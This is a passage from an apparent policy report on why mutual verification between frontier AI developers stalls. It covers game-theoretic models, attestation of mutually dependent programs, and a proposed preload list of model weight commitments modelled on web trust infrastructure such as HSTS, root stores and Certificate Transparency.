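According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have drawn different conclusions from it. If A agreed to a review on the same terms, B would learn only what the evaluator concluded and roughly what kind of evidence it used.

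## Why does mutual verification stall?

A and B would both gain from checking each other's claims, but most of the methods described so far need the developer's consent, so each may wait for the other to go first. Research on game theory, internet security and attestation offers four explanations. A developer that allows checks alone may put itself at a disadvantage, early adopters put resources into a method before it is useful, two checks can each depend on the other's result, and inspection exposes secrets. Solving one of these problems may not solve the others.

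### The risk of opening up alone

Suppose A and B must each decide whether to open up to inspection, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives made-up values for each outcome:

| | B opens | B stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| **A opens** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −2, B gets 2 |
| **A stays closed** | A gets 2, B gets −2 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If only A allows verification, B learns something about A's methods and A learns nothing in return. B is still worse off than if both had allowed it, because one-sided verification leaves them without an agreement that either can rely on.

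Let p be the probability, in A's view, that B will open. A's expected payoffs are:

- opening: 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2
- staying closed: 2p + 1(1 − p) = p + 1

If p is the probability A assigns to B opening, A does better by opening when 5p − 2 > p + 1, which means p > 0.75. If A thinks B is 70% likely to open, A expects 1.5 from opening and 1.7 from staying closed, so it stays closed even though it would prefer that both open.

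Both matching outcomes are stable. If both developers are open, one that closes lowers its payoff from 3 to 2. If both are closed, one that opens lowers its payoff from 1 to −2. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. B's choice depends on what B expects from A, so A has to estimate that expectation to predict what B will do. Two developers who both want inspection can stay closed indefinitely because neither is sure enough that the other will open.

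The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if a developer that stays closed, or only pretends to open, gets 4 instead of 2 when the other opens. Staying closed then has the higher payoff whatever the other developer does (4 against 3 if the other opens, 1 against −2 if it stays closed). Assurance doesn't help, because A would stay closed even if it were certain that B would open.

Changing the payoffs does help. Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a developer that only pretends to open, and being caught lowers its payoff by 3. Pretending then yields 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 on average, less than the 3 it would get by opening honestly. If openly refusing lowers its payoff by as much, the game is an assurance game again. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, but not the reverse, so a planner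 who doesn't know which game the developers are in should prepare for the prisoner's dilemma.

### Which game are developers in?

Researchers disagree about why mutual verification stalls, mostly in work on states racing to build superintelligence. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, a state's security equals its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always falls behind. This formula has no term for a disaster that would hurt both sides. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) focuses on such disasters and concludes that the race is a trust dilemma.

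The disagreement is therefore largely about how a state weighs catastrophe against defeat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates how likely a catastrophe would have to be to keep both sides in an agreement. In a simplified version of the calculation, the existing balance of power is worth 1, winning the race is worth 1.5 and losing is worth 0, and whoever breaks the agreement first wins 75% of the time. Breaking it is then worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, which is better than 1. If the race also has an 11% chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both sides with nothing, breaking the agreement is worth only 0.89 × 1.125 ≈ 1.00, about the same as keeping it. The paper's own estimate of this threshold is about 10%. The threshold depends heavily on how much a state values winning. If winning were worth 3, the chance of catastrophe would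 have to be about 56%.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show how the level of danger can determine which game companies face. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed), while safety research advances at a fixed speed. When the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Racing is the only stable outcome if this risk is low, and pacing, where the firms hold back to let safety catch up, is the only stable outcome if it is high. In between, both are stable, as in the assurance game.

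Two firms that start level with each other and with safety do better by pacing together than by racing together only if:

effective disaster rate > (1 − g) × (α − β)

Here α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If safety advances at half of full speed, α is 0.3 a year and β is 0.2, two firms that care only about profit gain from pacing only if the disaster rate exceeds 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.2), or 5% a year. Below that rate, verification would not persuade them to pace.

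These models are about slowing down, but they also have implications for how good verification has to be. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that in a trust dilemma, verification can be enough even if it is far from perfect. In the table above, A needs to be 75% sure that B will open. If mutual opening were worth 9 instead of 3, A would need to be only 30% sure.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) is less optimistic because the required level of monitoring rises over time. In its model, two countries pause AI development. Mutual racing and mutual restraint can both be stable, but each country is tempted to advance in secret. Restraint lasts only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a cheater could catch up with the frozen frontier faster, leaving the other side less time to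 respond. In Gan's main example, the country that is behind needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause and 5.74 months two years later. The agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the countries would never enter it. Gan's inputs are illustrative, so the dates are not forecasts.

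### Paying before the benefits arrive

Developers may also hold back for reasons other than distrust. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, studied why useful security technology spreads slowly. Its value to each user often depends on how many others have it, but installing it costs the first user as much as the last.

Suppose five developers could each adopt a shared verification method at a cost of 2, and each adopter gains 1 for every other adopter.

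| Number of adopters | Gain to each | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

All five developers would be better off by 2 if they all adopted, but the first to adopt loses 2 on joining and the second loses 1. A developer gains immediately only if three others have already adopted. Ozment and Schechter assume that users can adopt at any time without being penalized for lateness, so each does best to wait until adopting would bring an immediate net gain, and nobody adopts if everyone waits.

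This adoption problem resembles the assurance game in that both full adoption and no adoption are stable, but the loss has a different source. The first adopter loses because it has paid for a system that it has no one to use with, not because anyone takes advantage of it. Cheaper proofs would reduce that loss, while a promise by B to keep A's secrets would not.

The histories of SSH and HTTPS show how much early benefits matter. SSH, a secure way to log in to remote computers, spread easily because an organisation that switched got nearly the full benefit on its own machines. HTTPS, which lets a browser check that it has reached the right website, spread less easily at first. Site owners paid $20 to almost $1,000 for a certificate, and in 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 server certificates, compared with 40 million registered .com names. A developer that attests its own servers to catch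 intruders is like an early SSH user, while one that produces evidence mainly for rivals is closer to an early HTTPS site.

### What a missing proof means

Ozment and Schechter identify a further problem with technologies that prove where a message came from. Suppose Bob receives an unsigned email that appears to be from Alice. He should reject it as a forgery if Alice signs all her email, but it may well be genuine if she has never signed any, so he can't judge it without knowing whether she always signs.

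The same applies to model replies. Suppose A attaches a proof to every reply and the other four developers attach none. A customer receives a reply from a reseller that is supposedly from A's model but has no proof. If the customer accepts unproven replies, the reseller can substitute a cheaper model and leave out the proof. If the customer rejects all unproven replies, they lose access to the other four developers' models.

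Until the customer knows that A always supplies proofs, A does the work of supplying them and gets little protection. The gain of 1 per adopter in the table depends on everyone knowing who has adopted. SSH programs handle this by remembering which servers identified themselves on an earlier visit, which works if nobody attacked the first connection. A customer who is new to A has no such history and would need a trustworthy list of the developers that always supply proofs, called a preload list, which the next section covers.

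### Programs that contain each other's hashes

Suppose A and B agree to exchange evidence through two attested programs, each of which will send data only to the other. Each program needs the other's hash as a reference value. When A's engineers write the hash of B's program into their own program, they change its hash. B's engineers then have to update their copy of A's hash, which changes the hash of B's program, so A's engineers have to start again.

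*Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (Imamura, 2026) describes five existing ways around this. The simplest is for a trusted third party to supply the hashes while the programs are running, so neither program has to contain them. Another is to run the same program on both sides, with a setting that selects A's role or B's. In two others, the operators either load a list of approved hashes after the chip has measured the program or put the hashes in a part of the attestation report that doesn't affect the measurement.

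*MAGE* (2020) uses the fact that a computer hashes a file from beginning to end and can pause partway through:

1. Each developer hashes its own program up to a reserved space at the end, and records the intermediate result.
2. Both put the same table, containing both intermediate results, in the reserved space.
3. To find B's final hash, A's program takes B's intermediate result and continues hashing through the table.

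The table contains no final hashes, so it doesn't have to change when the hashes change. *Cerisier* (2026) models this scheme in a formal logic and shows two small programs attesting each other.

Imamura's solution uses a 1938 theorem, which implies that programmers can write a program that reproduces its own source code. A's and B's programs carry the same compact description of the pair. A's program uses this description to reconstruct B's source code, then compiles it and hashes the result. In a test with two small programs, this took just under seven seconds, compared with less than a tenth of a second to hash the source code alone.

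The drawback is that each side gets the other's source code. With *MAGE*, A and B could keep their code secret, but neither program could determine what the other's hash represented, so someone would still have to inspect the code. Under both schemes, changing one of two programs that check each other means rebuilding both. A and B update their software often, so they should probably keep the attested programs small and separate from the rest.

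Circular hashes are therefore an engineering problem with several working solutions. They can delay a system once companies A and B have decided to build it, but they don't explain why the companies haven't decided to.

### Programs that simulate each other

A similar loop arises when each side's decision depends on the other's. Game theorists have studied this by having two players submit programs that can read each other's source code before choosing whether to cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 4.

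An obvious program to submit runs the other player's program and copies its choice. But if both players submit it, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and neither finishes. An early alternative was a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. That works, but a single extra space in one program stops both from cooperating.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed changing the copying program so that, with a small probability e, it cooperates without checking. Otherwise, it runs the other program and copies the result. When two of these programs play each other, they form a chain in which each runs the other. Each step has a probability e of ending the chain, so the average number of steps is 1/e, or 20 when e = 0.05. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies that choice, so both players cooperate.

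A player scores higher by cooperating with this program than by cheating. A player that never cooperates gets 4 with probability e and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 3e. With e = 0.05, that is 1.15, compared with the 3 it would get by cooperating. Cheating would give a higher average only if e were above two thirds.

With three players, the method can fail because each program has to run two others. Each simulation starts 2 − 2e new ones on average, or 1.9 if e is 0.05. After ten rounds, about 600 would be running. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, so that they agree on when to stop.

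Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, took a different approach. Their program looks for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and refuses otherwise. This seems just as circular, but Löb's theorem, a result in logic, provides a way out. Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate":

1. If there is a proof of P, both programs will find it and cooperate, so P will be true.
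2. Step 1 follows from how the programs work, so it is possible to prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
3. According to Löb's theorem, whenever that statement is provable, P itself is provable.
4. A proof of P therefore exists. Both programs find it and cooperate.

A real program can't search for a proof forever, but later work showed that a limited search also succeeds if it is long enough. Oesterheld proved that the proof-based program and the one that sometimes cooperates without checking also cooperate with each other. This would help A and B, whose engineers would write their programs separately. However, proving what a large neural network will do may be impossible in practice, as Cooper and colleagues point out, while simulating it requires only the ability to run it.

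Companies can't simulate each other's decisions by running a copy, as programs can, but in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld suggests that laws and constitutions make institutions partly transparent in a similar way. If A and B each wait for the other to disclose first, they are stuck in the same loop as two programs that run copies of each other. Oesterheld's solution suggests that one of them should sometimes disclose a little without waiting. A later section covers conditional pledges, another way to break the loop.

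### Each wants the other to disclose first

In the first table, the −2 for opening alone mostly represents exposed secrets. If s is the payoff from opening alone and the other payoffs stay the same, A opens only if it thinks B will open with probability above (1 − s) ÷ (2 − s).

| Payoff from opening alone | How sure A must be that B will open |
|---|---|
| −5 | 86% |
| −2 | 75% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% |

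Verification methods that reveal less make a party more willing to open itself to inspection, even if it trusts the other side no more than before. This is a practical argument for zero-knowledge proofs and sealed evaluation. But the checks that would best reveal a hidden training run tend to need wide access. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who would work alongside staff, question them about their work and examine the hardware by hand. They would be hard to fool, but they would also learn much of what a competitor wants to know.

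Between states, openness can also be a military risk. For example, a rival with a full inventory of a country's chips would know which data centres to sabotage. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to verify compliance can threaten a state's security. The only burden of verification in Gan's model is the resources spent on monitoring, so adding this security risk would make the model's agreements harder to sustain.

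Secrecy also makes cheating more attractive. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain. A and B therefore have to reveal enough to rule out a secret lead without revealing how to build the models.

A could try to end the stalemate by disclosing first, but it can't be sure how B would respond because it doesn't know B's payoffs. If the payoffs in the first table are right, B would open too, because 3 is better than 2. If B is in the prisoner's dilemma version, it would stay closed and get 4 by taking A's secrets. Let r be the probability that B would open. A's expected payoff from going first is 3r − 2(1 − r), which is better than the 1 it gets from a stalemate if r is above 0.6.

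Even then, A may prefer to wait. If r is 0.8, going first is worth 2 to A, but if B goes first, A can look at B's evidence before deciding and is sure of getting 3. B may reason the same way, so both wait, although each would rather go first than wait forever. A disclosure is also hard to reverse. If it reveals a training method, rivals will still know the method even if the developer later stops paying for proofs that nobody uses.

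### What developers have said

OpenAI has suggested a coordinated slowdown at "critical junctures", and leaders at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said that slowing down collectively would be better, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises its argument as being that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools to coordinate don't exist yet. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Dario Amodei called for pacing in September and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support.

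A developer in an assurance game would say "we will if they will", but so would a developer in a prisoner's dilemma, because it gains if the others slow down. Even with the payoffs in the first table, a developer that plans to stay closed gets 2 instead of 1 if it persuades the other to open. So A has little reason to raise its estimate of p just because B says it is willing. Developers may have other motives too. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics warn government intervention could mainly protect established companies.

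The signatories of the July statement also disagree with one another. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he considers a planned approach better than a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Someone can support a joint slowdown and still object to on-site inspections.

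The statement's point about missing tools fits the adoption problem because developers can't adopt a shared system that nobody has built. None of these statements is about circular dependence between programs, which engineers can solve if the companies want them to.

Developers' actions are better evidence than their statements. Anthropic gave METR access without waiting for its rivals to do the same, but redacted much of the report, partly to keep its plans from competitors. This suggests that Anthropic objects less to inspection than to what rivals might learn from it. But this is one company's choice about one evaluator, and giving access to an evaluator that publishes only what the company allows is fairly low-risk.

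A stronger test would be to offer A and B a way to exchange evidence simultaneously, through a party both trust, while revealing very little else. If B still refused and the burden was small, A would have good reason to suspect that B stood to gain from not being checked.

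## What do trust anchors and preload lists change?

Before A and B can use each other's evidence, each has to know which keys to accept and when to treat a missing proof as a failure. Browser makers had the same two problems with websites. They dealt with the first by shipping root stores, which list the authorities whose signatures a browser accepts, and the second by shipping preload lists, which name sites that must always use an encrypted connection. The effect of such measures on adoption varied widely and seems to have depended mainly on whether browsers refused noncompliant connections.

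### Root stores

When a browser connects to a bank over HTTPS, the bank's site sends a certificate, a signed document that links the site's name to its public key. A certificate authority signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the name. The browser follows the signatures back to an authority in its root store, the list of authorities the browser maker has accepted, so the bank and the customer need no earlier contact.

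If 1,000 sites each gave their key directly to the same 1,000 customers, it would take a million exchanges. With one shared authority, each site proves its identity once and each customer gets the authority's key once, for a total of 2,000 exchanges.

Ma, Austgen and colleagues (2021), in *Tracing Your Roots*, looked at the 200 most common kinds of web client in a sample of traffic and identified the root stores behind 154 of them. Nearly all of these came from Apple, Microsoft or Mozilla. Those three don't agree on whom to trust, as Purushothaman, Thompson and Abdou (2021), in *Certificate Root Stores*, found when they compared the contents:

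| | Microsoft | Apple | Mozilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates in the root store | 432 | 159 | 158 |
| Of these, issued by governments | 61 | 11 | 9 |
| Website and other end certificates accepted | 585,595 | 585,567 | 584,854 |

Only 123 of the 503 different root certificates appeared in all three stores, yet the three accepted almost exactly the same websites. Purushothaman and colleagues think this is because a small number of authorities issue most certificates. Root stores can therefore differ a lot and still accept nearly the same websites, as long as they include the same authorities that sites use.

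Certificates from an authority that Chrome does not recognise can trigger warnings and error pages, according to Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026). Few sites would pay for a certificate that drives visitors away, so browser makers can set conditions for inclusion, such as regular outside audits.

### Refusing an unencrypted first visit

HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS) lets a site instruct browsers to use only HTTPS in future. The browser receives the instruction during a visit, so the first visit has no protection. Someone on the same wireless network could intercept that visit and keep the victim on an unencrypted connection. *HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)* (Hodges et al., 2012), the standard for the mechanism, acknowledges this weakness. A new customer of developer A is likewise unprotected on first contact.

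Mozilla's *Preloading HSTS* (2012) describes the remedy, a list built into Firefox of sites whose operators want HTTPS enforced from the first visit. Chrome had kept such a list since 2010. To join Chrome's list today, a site needs a valid certificate, HTTPS on every subdomain, and an HSTS instruction that lasts at least a year and includes the word "preload". Chrome's *Frequently Asked Questions* page explains that the site's certificate and instruction authenticate the request, so nobody has to vouch for the applicant.

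The list grew quickly once Google automated applications in 2014. *Upgrading HTTPS in Mid-Air* (Kranch and Bonneau, 2015) counted 1,258 domains in November 2014, about a quarter of them Google's own. *HSTS Preload List* (Garron, 2017) reported about 38,000 in October 2017, and *HSTS and preload in 2026* (2026) counted 94,628 entries in August 2026. About 5,000 of those entries cover whole domain endings, so the list protects many more sites than it has entries.

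Even so, the preload list can't explain most of the growth of HTTPS. *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (Helme, 2026) found that 658,038 of the million most popular sites redirected visitors to HTTPS, up from 62,043 in 2015. Only 53,019, or 6.5% of the sites that responded, sent an HSTS instruction that met the list's requirements. Kranch and Bonneau's study did find better use of HSTS among listed sites: 87.7% of those that sent the instruction did so securely and without errors, compared with 40.5% across the top million. However, careful operators may simply have been more likely to apply for listing.

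The preload list is becoming less necessary. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS rose from 30–45% of page visits in Chrome in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. At that level, a browser can try HTTPS everywhere and treat sites without it as exceptions. The Chrome team planned to start warning all users in October 2026 before their first visit to any public site without HTTPS. Chrome's page on the list, *HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)*, no longer recommends that sites join. A list of AI developers might also be temporary, needed only while most replies come without proofs.

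### DNSSEC before and after the signed root

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses of machines. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures. The root of the system signs the key for .com, .com signs the key for example.com, and example.com signs its own records. A computer that starts with only the root's key can check every signature in this chain.

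For years this chain had no top, because the root was unsigned. Anyone who wanted to check the records of a signed domain under an unsigned parent had to get the domain's key some other way and replace it by hand whenever it changed. As a stopgap, the Internet Systems Consortium, a nonprofit that develops DNS software, opened a lookaside list in 2006. Owners of these domains registered their keys there, and a computer that had the list's own key could look them up. The root's operators signed it in July 2010, which gave everyone a common anchor, and the consortium emptied its list in 2017.

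DNSSEC also lets a computer distinguish a domain that never had signatures from one whose signatures an attacker has removed. As Ozment and Schechter explain, each signed domain carries a signed table of contents, and its parent domain records whether the domain is signed. They proposed publishing other promises the same way, such as a record that a site always uses HTTPS. Developer A could use its own domain to publish a signed promise that its replies come with proofs. Customers would look up the promise when they needed it, so nobody would have to distribute a list in advance.

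The common anchor made signatures checkable, but most domain owners still don't sign. Helme found DNSSEC on 73,405 sites in June 2026, 9% of those that responded. Browsers open unsigned domains without a warning, so an owner loses little by not signing. Many owners also depend on their domain registrar to offer the setting. In the samples behind *HSTS and preload in 2026*, .com sites were 11 times as likely as .ru sites to use DNSSEC, but only 1.7 times as likely to use HSTS, which owners can turn on themselves. Resellers could become a similar obstacle for AI models, since their customers would see A's proofs only if the resellers passed them on.

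### Certificate Transparency

Any authority in a root store can issue a certificate for any site, so a single compromised authority can help an attacker impersonate almost any site. In 2011 intruders broke into two authorities, Comodo and DigiNotar. Kranch and Bonneau note that key pinning exposed most such incidents. Chrome ships with hashes of the keys that certain sites may use, so a certificate for one of those sites can fail the check even if it is validly signed.

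Certificate Transparency extends scrutiny to every site. An authority submits each certificate to public logs that accept additions but no changes or deletions. Each log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree and signs the root. To show that a certificate is one of 7.5 billion entries, the log supplies about 33 hashes, roughly a kilobyte. It can also supply a short proof that today's tree contains all of yesterday's, so changes to earlier entries can be detected. Site owners can find false certificates for their sites in the logs, though the logs do not stop an authority from issuing them.

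Browser makers made this nearly universal. Chrome required it for all newly issued certificates from 2018, and Apple followed later that year. *Characterizing the Root Landscape of Certificate Transparency Logs* (2020) reports that authorities were submitting certificates to comply with these policies. The logs that Google tracked grew from about 3 billion entries in January 2019 to more than 7.5 billion a year later. If an authority had refused, its customers' sites would have stopped working in Chrome, whereas domain owners lost no visitors by ignoring DNSSEC.

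For AI models, client libraries, coding agents and resale platforms play the browser's role, passing requests to developers' servers. If the popular ones rejected replies that lacked a promised proof, developers would have a strong reason to supply it. But developers write much of this software themselves, and a developer's coding agent is unlikely to reject replies from that developer's own servers.

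### A preload list for AI models

A list for models could copy the web's design, with one entry for each version of a model. For A's model, with the weights whose hash is *h*, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Developer | A, with its public signing key |
| Model version | A-Large, January 2027 |
| Weight commitment | *h*, the method used to compute it, and the evaluator's signature on it |
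| Evidence required | A valid proof within an hour for any replies the customer selects, up to 1% of the total |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027 |

The entry has to specify the proof system because different systems produce different commitments to the same weights. FlashProve's commitment is 6.5 MB, so the list would hold a hash of it and customers would download the commitment itself from A. The evidence field also has to match what A can supply. If it specified a proof for every reply but A proved only a sample, customers would reject most of A's genuine replies.

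The list also needs a rule for A's other models. Otherwise, a reseller could invent an unlisted name, such as "A-Large Turbo", and leave out the proof. Chrome's list closes a similar gap by requiring each entry to cover all of a site's subdomains. Here, A would promise that every model sold under its name has an entry.

The customer's software would then accept a proof for a listed model only if the proof matches the listed commitment.

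| | Valid proof | No valid proof when one is due |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and version listed | Accept the reply as coming from the listed weights | Reject it |
| Developer listed, version not listed | Reject the model name | Reject it |
| Entry expired | Get a newer list before deciding | Get a newer list before deciding |
| Developer not listed | Accept that the weights match the commitment supplied, with the model's name unconfirmed | Treat the reply like any unproven reply today |

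A developer must still count as listed after its entry expires. Otherwise, a reseller could block the customer's updates, wait for the entry to lapse and then leave out the proofs. This rule is safer, but A's customers may have to stop work if the list's servers fail for long enough.

A preload list makes one developer's proofs useful before other developers adopt them. Suppose a company buys 1,000 replies from each of five developers through a reseller and asks for a proof of every reply. Only developer A supplies proofs, and the reseller has substituted a cheaper model for 100 of A's replies. Without a list, the company can accept all unproven replies, including the 100 false ones, or reject them all and lose 4,000 genuine replies from the other developers. If a list shows that A supplies proofs, the company can reject the 100 and keep the other 4,900.

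### Keeping expected hashes outside the program

A signed list also removes the circular dependence between two attested programs that each contain the other's hash. Only the list keeper's public key goes inside the programs:

1. A and B each build a program that contains the keeper's public key, and hash the result.
2. The keeper signs a list that contains both hashes.
3. When the programs start, each loads the list and checks the keeper's signature.
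4. Each program requests an attestation report from the other and compares the hash in it with the list.

If B later changes its program, the keeper signs a new list and A's program stays the same. The programs must reject old lists, because A's staff could otherwise load one that still approved a version of B's program with a known flaw. A version number is not enough if a program loses its record of the last number when it restarts, and an expiry date may not be reliable because A's staff may control the machine's clock. Instead, the program can send the keeper a fresh random number, and the keeper can return a signed message containing that number and the current version number.

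Both programs now depend on the keeper's key. Anyone who stole it could approve a program that leaked A's evidence, and each side's attestation check would still succeed.

### Five developers, three of them listed

In the adoption example from the previous section, each of five developers pays 2 to adopt and gains 1 for every other adopter, so nobody wants to be first. Now suppose that A, B and C adopt together and are on the list from the start. The table shows each developer's net gain as D and then E join:

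| | A, B and C (each) | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After D joins | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After E joins | 2 | 2 | 2 |

D gains 3 from the existing adopters and gives up 2, so it joins without needing to predict what E will do. E then gains 4 and gives up 2.

This works only if the companies on the list still send proofs. If C has stopped but remains listed, D gains only 2 by joining, just enough to break even. The list also doesn't explain why A, B and C adopted. Google could start Chrome's list with hundreds of its own domains, but no AI company can fill three of the five places by itself. The next section covers other ways to recruit the first few adopters.

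A listing may also reduce the distrust between A and B. In the assurance game, A had to be at least 75% sure that B would open up. If B's entry runs for another six months and customers' software rejects B's unproven replies, B can't stop supplying proofs without losing business. That gives A a better reason for confidence than a statement from B's chief executive. But the entry commits B only to proving its replies, not to allowing inspections of its data centres.

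### Wrong entries and slow removal

A listed commitment can still be false. Chrome can test a site's claim by visiting the site, and the keeper of a model list could similarly send A some prompts and check the proofs. This would show that A can do what it promises, but not that its weights are the ones the evaluator tested, so the entry also needs the evaluator's signature. Listing a training-compute figure would add nothing, because the keeper has no quick way to test it.

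Chrome's list also shows how entries go out of date. Of the 742 non-Google domains that Kranch and Bonneau examined in 2014, 104 had listings that no longer served a purpose, often because the site had closed. Garron estimated in 2017 that at least 20% of entries were stale. In 2023 Chrome began removing sites that failed its requirements. DeBlasio's *HSTS preload list pruning* (2023) proposed removing a site only if it failed at least twice, two weeks apart, and from two different networks. DeBlasio's *FYI: HSTS preload enforcing continued requirements* (2023) reports that enforcement cut the list by almost half. If entries had expiry dates, stale ones would be removed automatically, but developers would have to keep renewing those still in use.

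Copying a list can introduce further errors. According to a message on an internet standards mailing list, *Re: HSTS preload flaw*, some domain endings were missing from the iOS versions of several browsers for over a year, and no browser maker seemed to know. Ma and colleagues found software whose copied root stores were almost two years behind Mozilla's.

Mistakes in preload lists are hard to undo. Chrome updates its list about every four weeks, and after a removal it takes several more months before most users' browsers stop enforcing the entry. *HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)* describes regular emails from site owners who joined the list without realising that some of their subdomains could not support HTTPS, and so made those subdomains unreachable. Key pinning was even riskier, because a site that lost its pinned key could lock out its visitors until the pin expired. Site owners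 therefore often had to list at least two keys. Browsers eventually dropped support for pins that sites set themselves, though Helme found 654 sites still sending them.

A failure in A's proving system would be like losing a key. Customers' software would start rejecting genuine replies, and A could not get off the list for months. Even without a failure, each FlashProve commitment runs out after about 16 million proofs. A service that answered a billion requests a day and proved 1% of them would need a new commitment in less than two days, which is too often for a list that changes every four weeks.

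One solution is for the list to hold A's long-term signing key, which A would use to sign each new commitment. A would also have to prove that every new commitment covers the same weights, because otherwise the evaluator's findings would apply only to the first. Websites don't have the problem of short-lived commitments because their HSTS entries can stay the same for years.

Size also limits a shipped list. *HSTS preload adoption and challenges* (2023), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, reports that Chrome's list is 18 MB for 120,699 entries, or about 150 bytes each. At that rate, a list of the 2.9 million model repositories on Hugging Face would take up over 430 MB. Such a list suits the few dozen developers that sell access to closed models, while users of open models can hash the files themselves.

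### Who controls admission?

Whoever keeps the list can exclude competitors or waive the rules for companies it favours. Google's root policy requires each certificate authority's value to Chrome's users to exceed the risk of keeping it. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* explains that the company withdrew default trust from two authorities, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, in 2025 because it no longer considered them reliable. These decisions rested on one company's judgement, though they may well have been right. Kranch and Bonneau noted that Google also added Facebook and Yahoo to the preload list although neither met the published requirements.

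On the web, Google mostly judges companies that are not its direct rivals. But a frontier developer that maintained the model list would decide whether its competitors' products worked in customers' software. Automatic tests like those Chrome uses for preload applications would leave less room for abuse than a general judgment about value and risk.

The keeper also needs penalties milder than removal. *No Root Store Left Behind* observes that removing an authority completely is often too drastic, so Mozilla and Google sometimes accept an authority for only some sites. Chrome was due to remove three root certificates belonging to DigiCert, a large authority, in July 2026 because Google wants roots that serve only websites. According to DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal* (2026), website certificates issued before the deadline would stay valid until they expired. If the keeper doubted A,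 it could similarly refuse A's new models but let existing entries run until they expired, giving A's customers time to react.

### One anchor, several anchors or a log

Rival states may not accept any single keeper. A Chinese verifier would not trust an American company's key, for the same reason it would not trust Nvidia's root key. Governments already disagree with browser makers about which roots to trust. Of the 61 government certificates in Microsoft's store, 49 appeared in neither Apple's nor Mozilla's. Mozilla takes public comments on applicants, and a government's record on surveillance or human rights can count against it. Microsoft accepts some governments on condition that they vouch only for sites under their own domains. A similar condition would not work well for AI, because rival states doubt each other's assurances about their own developers.

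Several keepers could share the job, but the risk of a false entry depends on how many of them have to sign it. Suppose there are three keepers, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of signing a false entry because of a stolen key, error or pressure.

| Signatures required | Chance of a false entry in a year | Who can block a true entry |
|---|---|---|
| One, from a single keeper | 1% | That keeper |
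| Any one of three | 3% | Only all three together |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | Any two together |
| All three | 0.0001% | Any one of them |

Root stores follow the second row, but with far more than three members. With 150 authorities, each with the same 1% risk, the chance that at least one fails in a year is 78%. For A and B, two of three is a reasonable choice if they can agree on a neutral third keeper. Two hostile states would probably each insist on a veto, which would give them the lowest risk of false entries but let either keep the other's developers off the list for reasons unrelated to verification.

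Anyone with standing can add an entry to a public append-only log, and everyone can see it. If A gave its evaluator one commitment and its customers another for the same model version, B could find both in the log. Each state could keep its own copy and compare its 32-byte root with its rival's to confirm that the histories match. But someone still decides who may write to the log. For example, each operator of a Certificate Transparency log chooses which authorities' certificates to accept, partly to keep out junk.

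Customers cannot tell from a log of commitments whether to expect a proof, because a developer could publish a commitment and then never prove a reply. They can tell from a preload list, but its keeper could show different customers different versions. Recording every version of the list in a log would solve both problems. The customer's software would accept a list only with proof that the log contained it, and A could watch the log for changes to its own entry.

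### What exists in December 2026

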